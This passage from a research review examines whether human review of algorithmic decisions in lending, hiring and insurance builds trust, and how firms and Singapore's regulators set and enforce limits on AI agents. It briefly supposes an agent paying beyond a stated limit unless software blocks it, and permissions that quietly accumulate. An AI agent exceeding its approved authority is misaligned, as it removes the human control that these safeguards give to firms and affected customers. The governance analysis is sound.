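The third arrangement is close to nominal review that is openly described as such. People rated it 0.36 points lower than real review, but still thought it fairer than full automation and about as fair as a human working without an algorithm. So a government that admitted its officials seldom looked past the algorithm would lose most, but not all, of the gain in perceived fairness from involving them. A government that used the third arrangement but claimed to use the second would keep the whole gain for as long as people believed it. The differences are modest, and people rated even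 the algorithm alone above the midpoint of the scale.

The smallest effects come from Britain. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2019 with 2,143 people on systems for issuing work visas and parking permits. An administrator processed every application, and an algorithm made 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of the decision. Cutting the algorithm's share from 100% to 25% made people 4 percentage points more likely to choose a visa system. For parking permits, the increase was 3 points when officials had little discretion and 1 point when they had a lot, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level.

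In the hiring experiment, involving a human added about 27 points. The wording probably explains much of the difference from the British experiment, where every system included an administrator, so participants never compared a human with software acting alone. It is also hard to picture an algorithm making 25% of a decision about a parking permit. If a bank advertised "75% human involvement", Ana wouldn't know whether a loan officer would decide her application. Human involvement also did not generally make up for a system's other faults, such as low accuracy or the lack of an appeal.

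### Appeals, and who hears them

Appeals had a steadier effect than human involvement. In the British experiment, removing the right to appeal lowered the chance that people chose a system by 9 points for visas and by 11 or 12 for parking permits. Among job seekers, the drop was 15.6 points. The right to contest the decision clearly made the procedure seem fairer to people who read about Kim's loan, but supervision by an employee did not.

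In 2023, Yurrita and colleagues compared two kinds of appeal. In one, the person affected could object and send new information, and the original decision-maker, human or software, would reconsider. In the other, a new human would decide afresh from the original file. Both raised perceived fairness by similar amounts, with no detectable difference based on whether a human had been involved in the original decision. An appeal therefore helped even when it went back to the same software. Review by a new human was rated higher only on whether the process met ethical standards. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lyons and others with a similar result, in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

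This could save a bank money, since letting Ana correct the record of her parental leave may help her more than having an officer reread the same wrong information. But even with an appeal, participants thought Kim had little say in the process. On a scale from −3 to +3, their ratings of Kim's voice averaged −1.84 without an appeal and −0.81 or −0.65 with one. In Martin and Waldman's experiments on companies, an appeal also did little to legitimise decisions based on something like race. A right to appeal seems to help when people accept the basis of a decision but think it may be wrong in a particular case.

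### Being judged and watching others

Job seekers judged systems that might reject them, whereas participants in the loan experiment read about someone else, Kim. The researchers chose a third person deliberately, because people tend to judge a process's fairness by whether they win or lose, and this can obscure their opinion of the process itself. The British participants were even further removed from the decisions in the visa task, because the applicants would be foreigners.

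Observers may not react as the people affected would. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain about using AI to allocate welfare benefits. Benefit recipients were more sceptical of AI decisions than non-recipients. Non-recipients also overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A government that consulted only the general public would therefore underestimate resistance, and a bank that asked its existing customers about automated refusals could make the same mistake.

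Asking observers to put themselves in the applicant's place may not solve the problem. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked people whether they would want each procedure if it affected them personally, and whether they would want it for the public. The answers hardly differed. The welfare surveys suggest that this is because people are bad at imagining being judged, though it might also mean that being judged makes little difference to what they want.

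However, experience with AI doesn't always increase the demand for human involvement. Three-quarters of the job seekers said AI had evaluated them before. Human involvement raised this group's likelihood of choosing a system by 26.9 percentage points, compared with 28.2 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Having software score a job application is also different from depending on it for next month's rent. Wang and colleagues note that their participants could apply elsewhere, which welfare recipients usually cannot do.

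Most of the conjoint evidence on whether people prefer humans or algorithms comes from observers. According to Wang and colleagues, Bansak and Paulson's 2024 experiment randomly varied performance and asked participants to judge decisions about others. Participants often preferred human decision-makers, but this could depend on how well each performed and on the setting. This result matches the general preference found in the hiring experiment, but it doesn't show how strongly the people affected by such decisions hold that preference.

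### Accuracy stated or left out

When a vignette specifies only whether a human or an algorithm decides, participants have to guess how accurate each is. If they prefer the human because they expect fewer mistakes, the experiment measures their opinion of the software's accuracy as well as their opinion of the limit on AI.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did not tell participants how accurate each arrangement was but asked them to estimate it. Participants thought that a human who always made their own analysis alongside the algorithm's would be the most accurate, and this explained much of why they rated that arrangement as fairer than a human working alone. It did not explain why they rated full automation as less fair than an unaided human, since they thought the two were about equally accurate. The researchers note that statistical models usually predict better than people, so participants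 probably underestimated the algorithm. This analysis is weaker than the rest of the experiment because the researchers did not randomly assign beliefs about accuracy, and participants may have called a process accurate because they found it fair.

The conjoint experiments avoid some of this guesswork by stating the error rate. Participants still preferred human involvement, strongly in the hiring experiment and slightly in the British one. Wrong guesses about accuracy therefore can't fully explain this preference, unless participants disbelieved the stated rates.

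Accuracy also had a large effect. Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 99% added 18 points in the visa task and 11 to 15 in the parking tasks, several times the effect of human involvement. In the hiring experiment, accuracy and human involvement had about equal effects. But the experiments tested different ranges of accuracy, and testing a wider range can make accuracy look more important, so these results don't show that Britons and Americans weigh accuracy and human involvement differently.

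People's answers also depend on what they compare AI with. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making makes the use of AI seem less problematic* describes a YouGov survey of 11,000 Europeans, in which thinking about human failings beforehand made people more accepting of AI. A loan applicant who has just read about prejudiced loan officers may find automated lending less alarming than one who has just read about a software error. A firm could exploit this by dwelling on human failings in its publicity, which would make people more willing to accept its software without telling them how well it works.

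### Stakes and kinds of decision

The claim about high-stakes decisions implies that human involvement should matter more when there is more to lose. Few of these experiments test this directly, and their results give it little support. Kim wanted the loan to buy a house in one version and to go on holiday in the other, and participants agreed that the house mattered more. But the supervising employee made no difference in either case, and the appeal helped about equally in both. A comparison with a human who made the decision, rather than supervised it, might have turned out differently. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also cite a study by Araujo and others in which people judged algorithms to be fairer than humans when the consequences were severe, as in bringing criminal charges.

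The kind of task may matter more than the stakes. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe work by Nagtegaal in which public employees thought human decisions were fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and automated decisions were fairer for simple tasks. This could explain why people want humans to judge job applicants but may accept a speed camera, even though a speeding fine can harm someone more than one failed application.

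Financial investment also seems to be an exception. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, asked 2,100 Hungarians about decisions in medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and investment. People trusted decisions more when a human was involved, except in investment. Relying on AI reduced trust less among people who understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had open personalities. So the same limit on AI may reassure a hospital's anxious patients but matter little to patients who are comfortable with AI.

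*Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) describes an experiment in which customers had to give up either control or results. The researchers asked 211 British adults to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income through a human expert or an algorithm. The expert and the algorithm each either gave advice, leaving the final decision to the customer, or invested the money automatically, and each promised a return of 3% or 21%. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The average was 3.75, not clearly different from the midpoint of 4.

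Raising the algorithm's promised return moved people 2.4 points towards it, while giving them the final say over its decisions moved them only 0.5 points. The difference isn't surprising, since the higher return would earn an extra £180 a year on £1,000. When the researchers repeated the experiment with small amounts of real money, having the final say had no clear effect.

Control mattered much more in dating. Another 210 people imagined that an expert or an algorithm was choosing a partner for them. Having the final say over the algorithm's choice shifted their preferences 1.7 points towards it, while raising the accuracy of its matches from 75% to 95% shifted them 1.3 points. Overall, they slightly preferred the human expert. Schaap and colleagues suggest that a good match is harder to define than a good return, and that having a stranger choose a partner for someone may threaten that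 person's sense of who they are.

The customer, not an employee of the firm, had control in these experiments, and the software acted on her behalf. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how borrowers like Ana would react to human review at a bank.

### Fairness, legitimacy, choice and trust

These experiments measured different outcomes, so a firm that wants to know whether human review builds trust can't treat their findings as one result. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach measured fairness, Martin and Waldman measured legitimacy, and Wang and colleagues mainly measured choice. Only Orbán and Stefkovics measured trust in the decisions, though Yurrita and colleagues measured perceived trustworthiness in 2025.

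A forced choice can make a small preference look large. If everyone thinks that a loan officer makes an otherwise identical process very slightly fairer, all of them would choose the process with the officer, even though their fairness ratings would barely differ. Horvath and colleagues asked the same people to choose between systems and to rate their fairness. In the visa task, 75% human involvement raised the chance of choosing a system by 4 points but perceived fairness by only 2. For parking permits, it had no clear effect on perceived fairness. The use of forced choices may be another reason why the hiring experiment found such large effects. However, its participants also rated how acceptable each system was, and the features came out in much the same order.

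People can also use a system they consider illegitimate. On a five-point scale, the job seekers' intention to apply to employers that use AI averaged 3.24, while their belief that such employers had the right to decide this way averaged 2.85. About 150 of the 1,919 doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply. An employer that measured satisfaction by counting applications would wrongly count these people as satisfied. Similarly, people who choose a system with a human may find it less objectionable than the alternative but trust neither.

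None of these experiments tested whether people would believe a firm's promise of human review. Participants read, as a fact about an imaginary system, that a human decides, and they had no reason to doubt it. Ana would read the same sentence on the website of a bank that wants her business. In EY's survey, fewer than half of respondents trusted organisations to follow their own AI principles. If half of all applicants dismissed the bank's promise and the rest reacted as the job seekers did, an effect of 28.7 points would shrink to about 14. An experiment could test this by telling some people that the bank promises human review and others that an outside inspector has confirmed it.

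## Experiments with real choices and real stakes

Survey participants risk nothing by saying they would prefer a bank with a loan officer. Other researchers have paid people for good decisions, or worked with a real bank and a real recruitment firm, so people lost money if they trusted the wrong adviser and lost the chance of a job if they walked out of an interview. In most of these experiments, the person using the software had control over it. In two, an employee of the firm had the final say, which is what companies usually promise.

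### Letting people adjust the software

People tend to abandon an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes, even if they have also seen it outperform a human. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether giving people a little control would change this. They asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict the percentile scores of 20 real American high-school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A student at the 70th percentile had done better than 70% of those who took the test.

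Participants made predictions about 20 students and could rely on their own judgment or on a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate predictions earned them up to $5. When participants had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, only 32% chose it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule it for 10 of the 20 students, 73% chose it. Participants with some control also predicted more accurately and earned more, because more of them used the model.

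A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far participants could move each prediction.

| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Almost as many people chose the model when they could adjust it by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust it by 10, even though a change of 2 is too small to correct a serious mistake. Participants seem to have wanted some control but cared little about the amount. In a third experiment, with 818 people, those who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose an algorithm for the next round. By then they had learned how large their errors were, and people normally give up on algorithms at that point.

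If so little control is enough, a firm could get people to use its software more by offering a control that does almost nothing. The desire for control also extends beyond AI. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people preferred even another participant's predictions when they could change them.

Dietvorst and colleagues replicated their main result with a different prediction task, but later experiments by others found smaller effects or none. Schaap and colleagues found no clear effect in the real-money version of their investment experiment. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found that control increased people's willingness to use an algorithm by only 7 percentage points, compared with 21 to 44 in the original experiments.

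### How control can raise use and lower accuracy

Sele and Chugunova used the same prediction task and model, but had participants choose between the algorithm and another person. This prevents overconfidence from affecting the choice, since people who think they can predict better than the algorithm have no reason to prefer a stranger to it. Over half of the 292 participants were students at the Swiss university ETH Zurich. The researchers selected the two sets of predictions so that they never differed by more than 2 percentiles, and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

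Participants chose a source four times, once before each set of five students. One group of 108 had to submit the source's predictions unchanged, while the other 184 could alter them as much as they liked. Each participant could earn up to 15 Swiss francs, depending on the accuracy of one prediction picked at random.

Participants who couldn't make changes chose the algorithm 66% of the time, so they showed no aversion to it. Those who could make changes chose it about 73% of the time. They were also more confident in the predictions they submitted, although those predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4.

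Participants adjusted the least accurate predictions less often and by smaller amounts, although adjustments would have helped most there. They changed 60% of the worst quarter of predictions, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the rest. When they changed a prediction, they moved it by an average of 9.6 percentiles in the worst quarter and 11.3 in the rest. They were as likely to change the algorithm's predictions as those from the other source, but they made smaller changes to the algorithm's, which suggests some automation bias.

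Participants changed 63% of all the predictions they received, so their review was more than nominal. A bank could likewise show that its loan officers are active by publishing how often they overrule the software, but it would also have to show that their changes are improvements.

The participants had little chance of spotting the model's worst errors because they saw only the same nine facts the model used. Those errors involve students whose results are unusual for people with the same facts, and nothing on the screen identifies such students. A loan officer who calls Ana can learn that she was on parental leave, so the experiment is a poor guide to how reviewers perform when they can get information the software lacks. Expertise might also help, though Sele and Chugunova point out that experts may pay less attention to good advice.

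Giving people control over a model's output can lead more of them to use it, but their adjustments can also make it less accurate. Suppose the model's average error is 17.5 percentiles, people's adjustments raise this to 18.5, and people who ignore the model are off by 23. If 32% use the model when they can't adjust it, the average error across everyone is 21.2. If 76% use it when they can, the average error falls to 19.6, even though the adjustments make the model's predictions worse on average. In Zurich, the alternative was as accurate as the algorithm, so participants gained nothing by choosing the algorithm more often, and their adjustments made the results worse.

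If a bank already runs every application through its software, letting officers change the result can't make the bank use the software more. It improves decisions only if the officers have information that the software lacks. The bank might still allow changes to please applicants. When Sele and Chugunova asked participants how often a human should stay in the loop for important decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), the average answer was 75, despite the participants' own record as monitors.

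### Correcting mistakes and losing trust

An employee who reviews software's output sees its mistakes every day and may come to trust it less than its accuracy warrants. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) revisit their 2020 finding that people who corrected an image-recognition system trusted it less and underestimated its accuracy, whether or not it improved.

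In the new paper's first experiment, 107 people checked a system that supposedly found human faces in photographs. The researchers had written its answers themselves and kept its accuracy at 80% throughout. Some participants only marked each answer right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes drawn around the faces. Those who corrected the boxes were more likely to think the system had gotten worse. Telling participants that the system was learning from their corrections made no difference.

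However, the two groups did not differ significantly in their estimates of its accuracy or in their answers to three questions about trust. Honeycutt and colleagues write in their summary that giving feedback lowered trust, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The experiment also isn't an independent replication, because the researchers reused the 2020 data for two of its four groups.

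The other two experiments used a more subjective task. Software sorted extracts from history and computer-science textbooks and highlighted the words that had influenced it most, and some participants could change which words it highlighted. Being able to do so had no detectable effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Participants in every group thought the system was improving, although it wasn't. Honeycutt and colleagues think that correcting an obvious error makes people remember it, while changing a matter of opinion feels like teaching the system to think as they do. That is plausible, but one task used images and the other text, so something else about the tasks could explain the different results.

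If the explanation is right, loan officers who correct factual errors, such as Ana's supposed unemployment, may lose trust in their software faster than recruiters who disagree with it about an applicant's personality. The explanation would also matter to firms that ask customers to report mistakes. Honeycutt and colleagues cite older research on teams, which found that people trusted a leader more if the leader considered their views, and less if the leader asked for them and then ignored them. A firm that invites appeals but doesn't read them might therefore end up less trusted than one that never offered them, at least once people notice.

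### A banker with the final say

In the experiments above, the people using the software also had control. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, came closer to what firms promise by giving the final say to a bank's employees and observing its customers. They worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. An algorithm produced advice about the loans, and bankers saw it before deciding what to recommend. The bankers changed the kind of advice customers got but did not make it worse on average.

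The researchers approached customers in the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer made a first decision, received advice, and then made a final decision. The researchers randomly assigned each customer to get advice from the algorithm alone, from a banker who had used the algorithm, or from a banker whose use of it they did not mention.

Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had the final say than when it came from the algorithm alone, especially for riskier investments. Because the advice was good, following it more closely also earned them more money. This is better evidence than a survey would provide that human control affects what customers do.

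The evidence about why the banker's involvement mattered is less encouraging. Customers followed the advice about equally whether or not they knew that the banker had used an algorithm, so they don't seem to have thought that a banker and an algorithm together gave better advice than a banker alone. A further online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made people more comfortable with the advice without making them expect it to be more accurate. If so, a banker who approved everything without reading it would probably have reassured them just as well. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that human involvement can reduce resistance to algorithmic advice "for better or worse", and customers might also have followed bad advice from a banker.

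The customers could also ignore the advice, and nobody was judging them. Ana can't ignore a refusal.

### AI interviews and human hiring decisions

The largest field experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), did involve decisions about people. The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. The jobs pay about $280 to $435 a month. Of 70,884 applications received between March and June 2025, 67,056 were eligible. Applicants were randomly assigned to three groups: 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

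A recruiter always made the hiring decision after reviewing the interview and the results of a language and reasoning test. The AI told applicants this at the start of the call. It only collected information, so recruiters had no AI recommendation to approve without scrutiny.

| Share of all applications leading to | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| A job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
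| A started job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| A job still held after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Offers rose by about one percentage point, or 12% in relative terms. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the workers hired were no less productive. After the experiment, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm, but the researchers had registered their plan in advance and the firm had no role in the analysis.

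These gains show that the AI was good at interviewing, but applicants' reactions give a better idea of whether they trusted it. About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to an AI. Among those who received an offer, 92% accepted after an AI interview and 94% after a human one, a difference that could be due to chance. Applicants also rated the two kinds of interview as about equally fair, though only 14% of those invited completed the survey. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that earlier studies had found that people reacted differently to highly automated interviews, including in how fair they considered them.

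Among applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI. That share is high given how few people in surveys want AI to make hiring decisions, but here the AI wasn't making them. Convenience probably explains much of the AI's appeal, since applicants could talk to it at any time, including as soon as the invitation arrived. The firm's procedure may also have raised the share, because the AI called applicants who hadn't chosen in time, explained how it worked and asked whom they would prefer.

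The experiment therefore shows that most applicants for these jobs will deal with an AI when a person decides, but not that the person's role is the reason they do. Every applicant the AI interviewed heard the same statement about the recruiter, and no group faced an AI that made the decision itself. Without that statement, 5% or 30% might have walked out. Applicants' cooperation is also better evidence of reliance than of trust.

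Letting applicants choose their interviewer can also hurt weaker applicants. Applicants who chose the AI scored slightly lower on the tests than those who chose a human, so an employer could treat the choice itself as a sign of ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes how Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used the data to model this. In their model, when employers consider the choice, stronger applicants gain and weaker ones do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random, even if everyone knows what the choice reveals. An employer could avoid this by hiding each applicant's choice from whoever makes the decision.

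### What a notice gives away

A notice that a person makes the final decision usually also reveals that software is involved, and this can reduce trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, studied how disclosing AI use affects trust in the user, in tasks ranging from communication to analysis and art. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people consistently trusted others less after learning that they had used AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

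Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It fell less, but still fell, among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI, so hiding it is risky. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* reports a similar loss of trust in news that readers knew AI had written.

At the German bank, by contrast, customers followed a banker's advice about equally whether or not they knew about the algorithm. Perhaps the banker's final say made up for the disclosure, or perhaps people expect banks to use software. Following advice also differs from trusting the adviser, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

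The effect of a notice should depend on what people believed before they read it. Suppose the bank tells Ana that software will score her application and an officer will then make the final decision. She may trust the bank more if she had assumed that the software decided alone, but less if she had assumed that an officer handled everything and now learns that software is involved. The conjoint experiment on hiring could not detect this loss of trust, because all its participants knew that AI was involved.

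If the law requires a bank to disclose that it uses software, the bank will suffer any loss of trust from the disclosure anyway, so it has less to lose by adding that an officer makes the decision. Where the law doesn't require disclosure, a bank might be tempted to mention neither the software nor the officer and risk being exposed.

### A field test of a published limit

None of these researchers varied what a firm published about its limits and then followed the same people for months or years. A bank could do this by having officers review every refusal, paying an outside inspector to check their work, and choosing at random which applicants read about both, about the officers only, or about neither. The bank wouldn't have to deceive anyone. It could then compare how many people in each group complete an application, complain, appeal, or return for another loan, and ask them how much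 they trust the bank.

If 20% of those who open an application normally complete it, the test would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 21%. That is feasible for a large bank, since PSG randomised 67,056 applications in three months. Keeping the groups separate would be harder, because applicants talk to each other and journalists may report the policy. A bank also can't easily show different policies to different investors or regulators, so researchers studying them would have to compare firms that adopted limits at different times.

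A longer test could also show whether any extra trust survives a widely reported error, and whether it disappears once people are used to the notice. The test would have to include applicants the bank turns down, since those who get their loan have little reason to care who decided.

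## The limits companies write down and publish

Before a bank or other firm can test whether a published limit on AI builds trust, it has to write the limit as rules about particular decisions, amounts and people. A statement such as "Humans make the important decisions" is too vague to build into software or to hold a manager to.

### From a principle to a rule

A firm should start by listing its decisions, not its tools or staff. Chief Talent Officer gives the example of a personnel manager who might reasonably let AI do most of the work on an FAQ page but very little in a review that could get someone dismissed. A rule that "personnel staff may use AI" would be too strict for the first task or too loose for the second.

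The firm then rates each decision. Dayos, a Singapore automation company, did this before an AI agent began handling its internal IT requests. It scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agent now handles the safest 60% of requests by itself. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and may not handle the remaining 10%.

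Such ratings are easy to get wrong. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, nobody can take back what the impostor copies. It also puts access requests in the safest group and permission changes in the most dangerous one, although granting access usually means changing a permission. Rules like these need worked examples of borderline cases.

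Next, the firm sets the most that AI may do in each decision. Chief Talent Officer calls this the "AI influence ceiling" and distinguishes four levels, shown here with Ana's loan application.

| Level | What the AI does | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Helps a person do the work | Summarises her bank statements |
| Inform | Supplies analysis for a person to weigh | Estimates her chance of default at 8% |
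| Recommend | Proposes an action or a ranking | Proposes a refusal |
| Determine | Produces a result that takes effect unless someone steps in | Sends the refusal letter |

The levels come from one writer's work with decision scenarios, and the writer says nobody has validated them as a measuring instrument. They can also overlap. For example, if the bank's cut-off is 6%, an estimate of 8% is effectively a recommendation to refuse.

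The right limit on AI's authority depends partly on the firm's other controls. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners, including people in banking and insurance, about AI in software engineering. From these interviews, they hypothesize that giving AI more authority than a firm's controls can support is dangerous, while controls heavier than that authority requires create needless friction. On this view, more autonomy doesn't mean a firm is more advanced. The researchers leave the hypothesis for others to test.

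Each decision also needs an owner, because responsibility for AI tends to be divided. A law firm's article on Mondaq describes financial firms in which technology, operations, compliance and risk departments each hold part of it and nobody sees the whole. PwC Singapore, which uses agents to draft sections of internal reports, divides the work among four groups but makes one person, the "use case owner", accountable for responsible use.

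The owner sets the thresholds at which a case must go to a person. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as payments, and unusual ones such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. It also advises firms to build these limits into the system where they can. An agent told not to pay more than $1,000 may still do so, but it can't if the payment software rejects larger amounts. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should block it.

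The firm also has to log what the AI proposed, who approved it and what happened. To test these records, Sharma suggests that managers pick one high-stakes decision an agent made and defend it as if under subpoena. If they can't trace it to a stated objective and a human's intent, Sharma says, the system shouldn't be running.

The last step is a review before the AI gets any more authority. Advisers disagree about what would justify the increase. Dayos plans to reconsider the forbidden 10% as safeguards improve, whereas Chief Talent Officer argues that a better system should not automatically get more authority. The right criteria probably depend on the decision. For a password reset, accuracy and security are nearly all that matter. In hiring, greater accuracy alone doesn't justify dropping appeals, because job seekers valued them about as much when errors were rarer.

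### An insurer's limits, as an illustration

The table below shows what a home insurer might end up with. The insurer and all the figures are invented.

| Decision | Most the AI may do | When a person must decide | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a claim of up to $1,000 | Determine | If the customer has already claimed twice this year, or the software's confidence is below 95% | Claims manager |
| Pay a claim of more than $1,000 and up to $25,000 | Recommend | Always: an adjuster approves the payment | Claims manager |
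| Pay a claim above $25,000 | Inform | Always: a senior adjuster decides after visiting the property | Head of claims |
| Refuse or reduce a claim of any size | Inform | Always: an adjuster reads the file and contacts the customer | Head of claims |
| Cancel a policy for suspected fraud | Assist | Always: an investigator decides and a lawyer checks | Chief risk officer |

The money thresholds apply only to payments, because a refused $900 claim may matter far more to the customer than to the insurer.

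The table still has a gap. A customer with $1,800 of damage could file two claims of $900 each, and the software would pay both, because the rule about earlier claims applies only from the third claim. The insurer could close the gap by applying the threshold to each customer's total for the year.

Thresholds also determine how many adjusters the insurer needs. Suppose it gets 100,000 claims a year and the software pays 70,000 of them. At 40 minutes each, the other 30,000 would take 20,000 hours, which is about 13 adjusters working 1,600 hours a year. Six adjusters would have only 19 minutes per claim. The insurer could publish the same table in both cases, so a customer couldn't tell from it whether the adjusters had time to follow it.

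### How limits erode

A firm can lose a limit without deciding to drop it. Chief Talent Officer describes how this happens to a screening tool. At first the tool summarises applications, and recruiters read them all. Then it ranks them, and because there are too many to read, someone sets a cut-off so that recruiters see only the top quarter. Later the cut-off starts to trigger rejection emails. The AI now determines who is rejected, and nobody approved that because the change came one setting at a time.

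Since a ranking with a cut-off already rejects people, an employer that required approval only for "automatic rejections" would notice one step too late.

This kind of erosion is also hard to detect. If the tool misreads military experience or a gap for caring for children, recruiters won't find out, because they never see the people it misjudged. In the 2022 survey of personnel staff that the article cites, 19% of organisations using automated tools said they had overlooked or excluded qualified people. That figure includes only organisations that noticed or suspected the problem.

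Individual approvals can add up in the same way. CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese technology company Tencent, asks before it edits a file, and that permission expires at the end of the session. But permission to run a type of command can last for the whole project. Each approval is sensible, but after a few months the agent may have broad permissions that nobody has considered as a whole. Tencent partly addresses this by having CodeBuddy ask again when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has already approved that type of command.

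Most firms buy their hiring software, so suppliers can change a limit too. Chief Talent Officer advises employers to ask whether a product ranks or rejects people by default, whether it logs every change to its settings, and whether recruiters can search the applicants it screened out. The drug company MSD goes further and by default confines outside suppliers' agents to the suppliers' own software.

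Removing a human approval step doesn't always erode human control. In October 2025, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding agents for its own employees only, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It tested further controls before widening access. It also let users run agents in a sealed-off environment where some commands need no approval, partly because constant requests were tiring the people answering them. GovTech deliberately replaced one control with another and recorded the change. IMDA recommends that firms record and classify such changes, and carry out a full review whenever they adjust an agent's autonomy.

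### Official guidance on agents

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, published in May 2026, acknowledges the weakness of human approval more openly than most. It says that nobody can continuously oversee every agent at scale, and that automation bias is a growing problem because people relax when a system has been reliable. It therefore tells firms to audit the reviewers as well as the software, using indicators such as how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long their reviews take.

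A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything, as IMDA warns, but it may also mean that the agent is nearly always right. A high rate doesn't prove that reviewers are doing their job well, as the Zurich prediction experiment showed. A firm could learn more by slipping files with known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, published a more technical proposal for finance called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists eight companies that helped develop it, including the banks HSBC and JPMorganChase and the insurer Manulife. SAFR is meant for agents that can act, which according to Fintech News Singapore include those that make payments, submit trading orders or approve credit.

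SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Suppose the invented insurer's agent proposes to pay $1,400 for a damaged roof. The checkpoint confirms that the agent is registered, finds the $1,000 limit in the rules that apply, and passes the claim to an adjuster. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), the system can deny an action, escalate it, execute it automatically or observe it. It records each outcome in a log that reveals tampering.

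A log like that could make a promise of human review easier to check, as the signalling argument requires. But it would show only that the adjuster received and approved the claim, not that she looked at the roof. An outsider would also need permission to see it.

Like the IMDA framework, SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. Its voluntary status could change. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that a minister said in October 2026 that the government was strengthening its frameworks for more autonomous agents.

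### Six companies' limits compared

Companies described their own limits on AI for IMDA's framework, so readers can compare a bank, several employers and software firms, and an AI developer.

| Company and use | What the AI may not do | How precise the limit is | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Singapore, owned by OCBC: drafts memos on where clients' wealth came from | Decide on credit, new clients or risk | Names the decisions, but only some of the points at which people review | Very little |
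| X0PA: hiring software | Settle the shortlist or the final choice without a recruiter | Names two stages, with no standard for the review | Very little |
| PwC Singapore: drafts internal reports | Supply text that staff use without reviewing it | Says who reviews and what they check | Very little |
| MSD: agents for 75,000 employees | Run at the highest levels of autonomy before automatic enforcement of its policies is in place | Five levels, with stricter approval higher up | Very little |
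| Dayos: IT requests | Deploy software to live systems, or change security settings or permissions | Three groups of named tasks | Very little |
| Tencent: coding agent | Edit files, run commands or fetch web pages without approval, by default | A rule for each type of action | Users can see whether it asks |

The limits in this small group are most precise for computer commands and IT requests, and least precise for hiring and clients' wealth, where a mistake could do more harm to a member of the public. This is probably because a firm can list the commands an agent may run, but can't easily write a rule for what counts as properly considering a shortlist. X0PA trains recruiters to expect the software to misread unusual careers, but does not say in its account whether they ever look at the people ranked near the bottom.

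Anyone can read the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but a rejected applicant can't see whether an employer obeys them.

Documents like these show what a firm has promised, but not whether anyone keeps the promise. "A recruiter approves the shortlist" could describe an hour of review or a single click. None of the six accounts reports how often reviewers changed the AI's output. The companies also chose what to describe, and a firm whose reviewers approve everything is unlikely to volunteer as a case study.

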